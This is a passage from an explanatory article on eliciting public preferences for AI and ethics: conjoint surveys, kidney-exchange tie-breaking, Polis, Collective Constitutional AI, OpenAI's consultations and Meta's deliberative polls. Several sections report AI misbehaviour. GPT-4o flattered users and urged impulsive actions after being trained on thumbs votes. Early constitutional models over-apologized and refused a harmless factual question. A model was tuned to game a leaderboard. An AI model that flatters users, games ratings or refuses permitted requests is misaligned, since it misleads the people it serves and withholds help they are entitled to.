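The team also published new data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age. In contrast, about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled answers away from the middle. The evidence on age is mixed, but both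 methods suggest that a carmaker who copied the crash choices would build in preferences about sex, fitness and status that most people don't want.

Equal treatment is hard to offer as an option in a survey about single crashes, because somebody dies either way. It is a rule for many crashes, so people can choose it only if the options are rules. Bigman and Gray offered such options in a third study, where 993 Americans chose between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people it could save, while the other's also depended on age, sex and status. The first car got 89.9% of the votes. This was also a binary vote, and it revealed a preference that didn't show up in millions of votes about individual crashes.

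### Using public choices to allocate kidneys

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets can tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used the public's choices to break these ties.

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which features of a patient the rules should consider and which they should ignore. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behavior (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9) came next. The researchers then made eight hypothetical patients by giving each of these three features two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis,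 and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs of these patients.

In 19 of those pairs, one patient is at least as favorable as the other on every feature, so only the other nine made people weigh one feature against another.

Freedman and colleagues scored each patient directly and also built scores from the three features. The published table seems to list the feature-based scores beside the wrong patients, because those scores fit the model's formula only when read in order of the patients' ID numbers. In that order, the scores imply part-worths of −2.4 for being 70 rather than 30, −2.0 for heavy drinking and −1.2 for cancer in remission, so participants penalized heavy drinking about 1.6 times as much as cancer in remission.

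In simulations of five years of matching, the standard and adapted software each matched about 62% of patients. But the adapted software matched the most favored type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favored. Almost all of the change affected patients who are hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

The order of the scores was enough for breaking ties, and their exact values hardly mattered. The original scores ran from 0.003 to 1. When Freedman and colleagues replaced them with scores from 0.993 to 1 in the same order, the software matched almost the same mix of patients.

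The scores would matter a lot if the software could trade one patient against several. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks scores 1, while the same patient with cancer in remission scores 0.236. By those scores, saving one patient of the first kind would count for more than saving four of the second. Freedman and colleagues warn against reading the scores this way, because the gap reflects how rarely people chose the second patient, as with the spelling fix that wins 99% of its votes. To weigh numbers of patients, they would have needed to ask people about numbers, for example by having them choose between two patients of one kind and three of another.

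### Whether people make the same choice again

Freedman and colleagues had each participant judge each pair once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) checked how stable such choices are in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people to make 60 choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order.

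In the larger of their two studies, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three repeated choices where nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time on the three controversial ones. These figures overstate consistency a little, because a person's usual answer is whichever patient they picked more often. Someone flipping a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average. Only five of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answer every time on all six choices.

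As the logit model assumes, people changed their answers mostly on close calls, where their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. The inconsistent answers also took longer than the consistent ones, so haste doesn't seem to explain them.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs of patients, not much more than the 78% for models of two different people. When they simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error, models of the same simulated person from different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same real person may therefore come from having only 60 choices per session, and the rest from people changing how they decide.

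Occasional changes of mind matter little to a developer who wants the average weights of a large population, as long as they mostly cancel out. They matter more for a chatbot that learns one person's weights from a single session. Real users may also be less consistent than these volunteers. Of the 82 people who started the larger study, 52 gave enough answers for the analysis and 29 finished. Those who stayed were probably more careful than those who left.

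### Trade-off studies about AI

Health researchers have used conjoint methods to ask what patients want from AI. *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment* (2026) reports on a representative sample of 533 Australians who chose between AI systems for cancer treatment. The systems differed in accuracy, independence from clinicians, cost to the patient, treatment time and data privacy. On average, people preferred more accurate systems, shorter delays and clinician oversight. But they fell into four groups that made different trade-offs between cost, speed and ethical concerns, so a system built for the average patient might suit few of them.

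Because cost was one of the features, the researchers could also convert part-worths into money. If an extra $100 has a part-worth of −0.5 and a clinician's oversight has one of 0.8, oversight is worth $160. Respondents never have to name a price, so this method avoids preference reversals between choices and prices. It doesn't avoid the problem that a dollar means less to richer patients.

Facing a trade-off may also change people's priorities, especially if they form their preferences only when asked. An and Zhu (2026) have registered an experiment to test this, *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, which is due to end on December 31, 2026. They plan to ask 2,000 people to rate the importance of efficiency, safety and privacy in AI traffic management on a scale from 1 to 9. Most will then make two choices between systems that differ on all three, while 200 will read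 a neutral description instead. Everyone will then rate the three goals again.

The design may be too weak to detect a change. Two levels of each feature make eight possible systems, which form 28 pairs. As in the kidney survey, 19 of those pairs contain one system that is at least as good as the other on every feature, assuming that people prefer less data collection. If every pair is equally likely, about 46% of the people making choices will never face a trade-off.

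Most polls about AI don't ask for trade-offs. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about four goals for AI outputs, and found the strongest support for accuracy and safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of US adults agreed that AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals, so their answers don't show how much innovation they would give up for more control.

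### What happened when Fathom named the costs

Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, designed a survey to find out what Americans would give up. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), 2,036 people answered it online between January 29 and February 4, 2026. They first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then judged principles that came with a drawback, and finally chose between competing positions.

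Fathom's *AI Governance* highlights answers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The table combines its figures with those from Axios.

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better, with no cost named | 83% in favor |
| International cooperation | 47% in favor |
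| International cooperation that requires the US to cede control | 34% in favor |
| International coordination on AGI, or full US control of its own AI | 49% to 41% |

The fairest measure of how naming a downside affects support for slowing AI is the drop from 47% to 34%, where the main difference between the questions is the loss of control. The larger drop from 83% to 34% also involves a change of subject after the first row. Someone could want American companies to slow down and still distrust an international agreement. None of the four questions asks people to weigh a slower pace against, say, lower economic growth.

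The last two rows also show how much the question format can change the results. Both describe giving up some national control for cooperation, yet 34% supported it when asked about it alone and 49% chose it over full US control. Someone who dislikes both options can reject the proposal when it appears alone, but has to pick one or decline to answer when the two appear together. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) offered 1,002 registered voters a similar choice. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

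Mentioning a drawback did not always reduce support. In Fathom's survey, 87% considered accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% considered verification important even if it slows innovation. These drawbacks are vague, and the first falls mainly on companies. People's priorities were less clear when they had to choose between specific policies. About 90% considered child safety very important, but Fathom found the public split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster release with continued monitoring.

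Fathom's questions mention downsides without saying how large they are, so the answers can't show how much of one good people would give up for another. "Even if it slows innovation" could mean a delay of a month or of ten years. In a conjoint version, researchers could vary the length of the delay, the number of countries taking part and the effect on household income, then estimate how long a delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk.

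### How trade-off surveys can mislead

Respondents often make assumptions about features the researchers left out. If the hospital's survey doesn't mention price, patients may assume there is a fee for a chatbot that keeps no data, and so choose it less often. The part-worth of privacy then includes their dislike of the imagined fee. In the kidney survey, people may have preferred the 30-year-old because they expected a younger patient to gain more years of life. Boerstler and colleagues listed the expected gain as a separate feature, but adding features gives people more to read and compare.

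Some people won't trade one good for another at any exchange rate. Suppose a quarter of the hospital's patients always choose the chatbot that keeps no data, and the rest always choose the more accurate one. When the two conflict, the more accurate chatbot gets 75% of the votes whether its accuracy is ten points higher or two. A logit model fitted to these choices may still produce a finite exchange rate, but that rate would describe none of the patients. Researchers can detect such refusals by varying the accuracy gap and checking whether the votes change. They could then report separately on the people who refuse to trade, and the hospital could decide whether to treat privacy as a fixed requirement.

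Long surveys tire people. Tired people make more random errors, and they may also simplify the task by looking only at the first or most familiar feature, which inflates its part-worth. Boerstler and colleagues randomized the order of the features, which at least spreads this effect across them.

The choices in these surveys are also usually hypothetical. The Moral Machine team notes that nobody can yet observe which ethics people would choose when buying a self-driving car. Chatbots are easier to test. Developers could offer real users a choice between a more accurate version that stores their conversations and a less accurate one that stores nothing, then compare the users' choices with the survey's predictions.

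The range of levels affects how important a feature looks. In the kidney survey, age had the largest part-worth, but the patients being compared were 40 years apart. If each year counted equally, a ten-year difference would have a part-worth of about −0.6, half that of cancer in remission, and age would look like the least important feature. A wider range can also change people's answers, because they may pay more attention to a feature that varies a lot. Researchers should therefore state the levels whenever they claim that one feature matters more than another, and use levels that the developer could offer.

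Finally, average effects can differ from what most people prefer, as the political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik showed in 2022. In the earlier charity example, 60% of users are sighted relatives who slightly prefer diagrams and 40% are screen-reader users who need text. Suppose a conjoint survey offers them chatbots that differ in format and accuracy. The relatives always choose the more accurate chatbot and use format only to break ties, while the screen-reader users always put format first.

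Suppose 60% of users are relatives, who are 25 percentage points more likely to choose a chatbot that uses diagrams instead of text, and 40% are screen-reader users, who are 50 points more likely to choose one that uses text. The average effect of text is then 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25, or +5 points, even though 60% of users prefer diagrams. Kirk Bansak and other political scientists defended this average in 2023 because it correctly describes how a feature changes an option's average share of the vote.

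The result may even be an improvement for the charity, since it gives more weight to the people with more at stake. But the result depends on which other features are in the survey. If the researchers drop accuracy, the relatives choose by format alone, and diagrams win by 10 points. A preference counts as strong in the average effect if it outranks the other features in the survey, so the researchers can change the winner by changing the list of features.

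## Systems in use that run on votes

Binary votes already help to tune chatbots, rank them and write their rules, whereas researchers have used trade-off surveys mainly to study what people want. The organizations that collect binary votes have published accounts of how they worked. Some of the failures they report happened because each vote carries so little information, but others would probably have happened with almost any format.

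### Thumbs and flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that caused the model to flatter users. The new version also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and began restoring the previous version the following Monday.

Votes from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons contributed to sycophancy in an April 2025 update, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting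 flattery.

A small change in how the signals are weighted can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the candid answer wins 0.74 to 0.66. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI didn't publish its real weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed.

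A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user found the advice sound or just pleasant, so the format did lose relevant information. But a five-star rating could have failed in the same way. If users give the flattering answer five stars and the candid one three, the ratings still favor flattery, and a method that used the size of the gap would reinforce it more strongly.

The format doesn't seem to have been the main problem, judging by OpenAI's other measures. Before the release, the company tried the new version on a small number of users. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices between two answers, and how people use the product. Although usage isn't a vote, the results as a whole still seemed to show that people liked the update. All these measures capture what users like at the time, which often includes flattery.

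In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It could do that and still use binary votes. Asking users a month later, "Did this advice turn out well?" would give a very different result for the business plan.

The best warning came from expert testers who tried the model before launch, some of whom thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. Their impressions were open-ended but vague. Nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it released the update because trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests and block future launches over testers' concerns, even when user data looked good.

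### Leaderboards and the appeal of long answers

Visitors to the website LM Arena enter their own prompts and vote on the answers. The site turns these votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. A visitor who asks about something they don't know can't easily check the answers, so length and layout may influence the vote.

In August 2024, the site's operators introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term for style to the formula:

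ln(p / (1 − p)) = sA − sB + β × d

Here p is the probability that model A wins, sA and sB are the two models' scores, d is their difference in style, such as length, and β measures how much that difference affects votes. The operators estimate β from the votes together with the scores. They included length and the amount of formatting, and found that length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold text. The β for length was about 0.25, with d measured in standard deviations, so between two equally good models, one whose answers were longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of the time.

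If model A wins 60% of its votes against B with answers that much longer, the uncorrected gap is 0.41. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.16, so the formula predicts that A would win only 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. When the operators applied the correction, some small models with long, heavily formatted answers, such as GPT-4o mini, dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

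AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge votes in place of people, provides a direct test of such a correction. When its developers asked one model to write either briefly or at length, the model's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from about 23% to 64%. After they corrected for length, it ranged from 42% to 52%, so the correction removed roughly three quarters of the effect.

A longer answer can be better because of what it adds, such as a paragraph in an answer about warfarin on what to do if bleeding starts. A correction for length and formatting would still attribute part of that answer's advantage to its length. The correction also works only for features that someone has thought to measure, and counting words and headings does not detect flattery or confidently stated errors.

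Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, optimized for conversation, which reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when it was added. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customized to appeal to voters. Once a ranking has commercial value, its votes may become a less reliable measure of quality, and developers would have the same incentive to tune for graded votes.

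### Polis and agreement across groups

Participants on Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, write statements for each other to vote on, whereas leaderboard voters judge answers that companies have produced. They can vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each Polis statement. Governments and citizens' groups have used Polis to find positions that people with different views can accept.

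Polis builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because few people vote on every statement, so the software fills them with estimates. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together. It groups participants by their positions on the map, so they don't have to state their age or party.

To score a statement, Polis estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees with it, and multiplies these probabilities together. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, suggests adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes:

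consensus = the product, over all groups, of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

These additions give a group with no votes an estimate of one half and keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. Suppose 100 people in group A and 40 in group B vote on two statements.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Total agreements | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 40 | 100 of 140 | 81/102 × 21/42 = 0.40 |
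| Statement 2 | 60 of 100 | 28 of 40 | 88 of 140 | 61/102 × 29/42 = 0.41 |

Statement 1 has 12 more supporters, but statement 2 has the higher consensus score. The formula gives both groups equal influence whatever their size, so statement 2's advantage in the smaller group outweighs its disadvantage in the larger one.

Anonymous totals could not produce this result. If 71 people in group A and 29 in group B had agreed with statement 1, the total would still be 100, but the score would be 0.50 and statement 1 would win. Polis can tell the two cases apart because it records which votes came from the same person and uses each person's votes on other statements to find the groups. This is a practical use of the linked votes that Ge and colleagues studied in theory.

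The formula also divides agreements by all votes, so a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree", whether or not the participant meant it that way. The "pass" option therefore helps Polis much less here than it would if the formula distinguished uncertainty from opposition.

A small group can also block a statement that almost everyone else supports. The Computational Democracy Project describes this as intentional. If all 100 members of one group agree and all ten members of another disagree, the score is 101/102 × 1/12, or 0.08. A statement that 29% of each group supports scores about the same. This scoring method protects minorities, but it doesn't measure how strongly the ten people object. In the earlier charity example, it would help the screen-reader users only if their votes on other statements placed them in a group of their own.

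The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 90% of every group supports scores about 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* notes that there is no single right way to divide participants. A consultation with a fixed cutoff can therefore accept or reject a statement because of how the software drew the groups, even when nobody's vote changes.

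### Turning public votes into a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public participation in technology, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process and the model trained on the resulting rules. The researchers recruited 1,002 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region, except that everyone had to have some familiarity with generative AI. In pilots without this condition, many people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

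Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers then turned these into a constitution in five steps:

1. They removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to carry out, and reworded some others. This left 275.
2. Polis divided the participants into two groups, and the organizers ranked the statements by consensus score.
3. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723.
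4. They merged statements that expressed similar ideas.
5. They rewrote each result as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

The votes determined how the statements ranked, but not how many went into the public's constitution. Huang and colleagues based that number on how many ideas Anthropic's own constitution contained, partly because they expected training to work more reliably with a constitution of familiar length.

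The published totals work out at about 38 votes per person, so a typical participant judged only 14% of the 275 statements, and a typical statement received about 139 votes. Both accounts of the project give a lower average of 34 votes per person. If a statement's 139 votes came equally from the two groups and 85% of each group agreed, its score would be about 0.72, right at the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.82. The median score was 0.70, so chance probably determined whether many of the statements near the middle became part of the constitution.

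Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that each statement's voters were a random sample. People who joined early could not vote on statements that others had yet to write. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* notes that some participants may never have seen ideas similar to their own because of how Polis chooses which statements to show. Anthropic merged duplicate statements partly for this reason, but acknowledges that keeping them might have represented majority opinion better.

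### Who writes the statements

Participants can only support ideas that someone has put on the list. Huang and colleagues started the list with 21 examples, seven of them directly from Anthropic's constitution. They think the examples made little difference to the outcome, because participants added so many more statements. But participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before they could add a statement. The first people to add one had therefore read all 21 examples, and their statements became examples for others. Huang and colleagues found in pilots that people needed examples to guide them, which is a reason to expect that the examples influenced what they wrote.

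The organizers also shaped the list through moderation. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do so. Anthropic published this and other decisions, and said that reasonable people could disagree with them. An open list gives the public more influence than a fixed questionnaire, but somebody still has to decide which statements are relevant and what they mean.

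Participants mostly agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues scored how divided people were on each statement as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The median score was 0.25, which is what a statement gets if 85% agree, 10% disagree and 5% pass. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, people may share a principle and disagree about how to apply it. People who agree that an AI should be respectful may, for example, disagree about what a respectful answer about abortion would be.

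The constitution often doesn't cover the questions on which people disagreed in principle. It excludes a statement that AI should put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another that AI should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. A chatbot must still answer questions that involve this conflict, so excluding both statements leaves the decision to the model and its developer. Huang and colleagues also gave every principle equal weight and left trade-offs between principles to the model. A participant who thought accuracy mattered ten times as much as friendliness could not express that by agreeing with both.

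### What the public constitution changed

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described what an AI should do more often than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues used a method called Constitutional AI to train two models that differed only in their constitutions. For each prompt, a grader model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle. The method thus converted the public's votes on principles into an AI system's binary votes on answers.

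| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, from human comparisons | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows use the Elo scale, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the difference in harmlessness as only just significant, while Anthropic's blog post reports no significant difference. The paper's results table labels the same scores "harmfulness", so it is not certain which model did better on this measure.

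The clearest change was in social bias. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, which included age, race and religion. The drop was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

The public model was also slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions. Its answers to survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for impartiality, so they may have wanted this even though it made the model match the population's opinions less closely.

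The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

None of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. Both models were trained on prompts that Anthropic had chosen for its own constitution, and some of these prompts had little bearing on the public's principles. Anthropic now thinks this was probably a mistake. Early versions of both models weighted harmlessness so heavily that they could respond to "hey" by apologizing for their previous harmful answers. The team fixed this by reducing that weight, without a public vote.

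The project shows that simple votes can produce usable principles and a measurable change in a model. It didn't test whether graded answers would have produced better principles, because it compared two constitutions rather than two ways of asking the public.

### OpenAI asks for rankings and reasons

OpenAI has tried a richer format. It ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which it mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and then published the results of a public consultation in August 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 participants in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

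For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and explained their ranking, in their native language if they wished. They also scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own. A ranking of four answers can carry up to 4.6 bits, and the explanations can add exceptions that the ranking leaves out.

OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, then compared its rankings with the participants' rankings. It didn't ask participants to read the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time. The company doesn't report how often participants agreed with one another, which would help show whether 80% is high. The reasoning model had already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that data and not the Spec.

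Disagreements centered on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model searched for patterns in the rankings and explanations, suggested changes, and tested which ones improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the AI to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But reading every response would be impractical with many more participants.

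OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others because of principle or feasibility. Its internal reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to judge, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable large-scale political manipulation. The company also said it was less likely to accept changes to the most authoritative rules. It never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

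Even with the richer format, participants still judged each case in isolation and didn't have to weigh one principle against another. For example, someone could favor more permissive rules on erotic content without considering children's safety. OpenAI concluded that it needed methods that give people more context and more time to deliberate.

### How much written guidance can carry

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public consultation as one way to revise the company's written guidance. Such guidance can state exceptions and priorities explicitly, but a model may not follow it. In April 2025, GPT-4o flattered people even though the Model Spec already discouraged flattery.

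The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec gives models more guidance on what to do when instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities. The passage also warns against the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what someone really wants. The Spec instead tells the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked, such as regretting an angry email, and then leave the decision to them.

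This conveys more than a thumbs-up could, but it still leaves hard choices open. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec's five values often conflict, and he criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are obvious and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. A list of values without difficult examples has the same weakness as a Polis constitution whose principles all have broad support.

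Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Ratings and votes are a reasonable source of information about style because the user is usually the best judge of it. However, under the Spec, the model should not adopt a view just because it thinks users want to hear it, though they can ask it to argue for one.

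OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of its reward signals, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its models' objective now comes from the Spec and how much from people's reactions to answers. In October 2026, the company was still exploring new ways to train models on the Spec's values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with the balance the new version strikes.

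## Polls that let people study and discuss first

OpenAI concluded that people need more context and time before they judge AI policies. Critics of opinion polls have long made a related complaint, that many people who answer a poll have never thought about the question before. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indications of how the public might judge different proposals for regulating AI.

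In the late 1980s, the political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. According to the website Democracy Technologies, organizers have used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and it played a part in constitutional changes in Mongolia.

### How a deliberative poll works

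Fishkin directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran three deliberative polls on AI with Meta between 2023 and 2025. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the first, a weekend of online discussion about chatbots in October 2023. It followed the usual steps:

1. The organizers recruit a sample that resembles the population. In 2023, the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 4,000 people in each of four countries: Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.
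2. Everyone answers a first survey. People rated most of the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks the briefing first.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, which Meta puts at eight to ten people. Software moderated the video calls by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had stayed quiet and intervening when someone was uncivil.
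5. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answers them in front of everyone.
6. Participants answer the survey again.
7. The organizers compare the changes with those in a control group, whose members answer both surveys but don't join the discussions.

Participants don't have to agree on anything. The result is a set of individual opinions from people who have had a chance to think.

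The method is meant to make answers better informed, and it partly does. After the weekend, German, Spanish and American participants scored 3 to 21 percentage points higher on each of the five factual questions about chatbots. But only 33% of Brazilian participants could then say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to state false information as fact), up from 25%. Participants also became more willing to take a position. In Germany, the share who didn't know whether chatbots built for amusement should favor edgy answers fell from 19% to 5%.

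A rating from 0 to 10 can carry at most 3.5 bits, even after people have studied the issue. After the discussions, Americans gave an average rating of 6.96 to letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it, and 7.50 if users can also view and delete their chat history. That half-point gap doesn't show how much convenience people would give up for the right to delete. Organizers could find out by ending the weekend with a conjoint survey instead of ratings.

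### What changed, and what would have changed anyway

The 2023 discussions had 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108. The largest shifts in support or opposition were about 16 percentage points. In Spain, the share who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose from 38% to 54%. In the United States, opposition to chatbots using past conversations without telling the user rose from 36% to 52%.

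The table shows the average ratings for that second proposal, on the scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Change | Change in control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

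The last column is the best estimate of the event's effect. In Germany, people who discussed nothing changed about half as much as those who took part, and the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. Answering a survey may make some people think harder about a topic, and both groups could read the news.

Among Americans, support for keeping an entertaining chatbot within its persona rose from 43% to 58%, mostly because fewer people answered "don't know". The average rating rose by 0.58, but it also rose by 0.30 in the control group, and the difference between the groups is again not significant.

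Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 proposals in four countries, which makes 144 comparisons. Thirty showed a significant difference: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. If the event had no effect, about seven would show one by chance. So the discussions changed opinions, but on most proposals any change was too small to detect with a few hundred people per country.

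The German results are the least secure. Participants and controls there already disagreed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Five of the eight German shifts concern those proposals, and in all five the two groups moved closer together, as one would expect if their first answers had differed by chance. The average rating for letting people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person fell by 0.12 among participants and by 0.57 among controls. The comparison counts this difference as a significant rise in support due to the event.

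### From chatbots to agents

The second poll, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports a sample of 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) adds a control group of 1,033. Participants considered 19 proposals. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the lab's parent center, participants wanted users to choose actively what an agent remembers, instead of having memory on by default or being asked only once.

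Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the third poll, held in November 2025 with 503 people from India and the United States. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these if the user had safeguards, such as approving an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language. The lab planned another round for 2026 with more companies.

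Many of these findings are conditional ("yes, if"), which makes them easier for a developer to use than a plain yes. But the organizers write the conditions into the proposals, and an ordinary survey can do the same. Before the discussions in the 2023 poll, 44% of Americans favored letting chatbots use past conversations without the user's knowledge, and 67% favored it with the user's knowledge. Afterward, the figures were 34% and 75%. The weekend of discussion widened a gap that already existed, though support for secret use also fell in the control group.

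### What Meta did with the answers

Broxmeyer (2024) announced the 2023 results for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta later credited the poll with guiding user notifications, its approach to chatbot memory, and a decision to give AI agents a more neutral default style.

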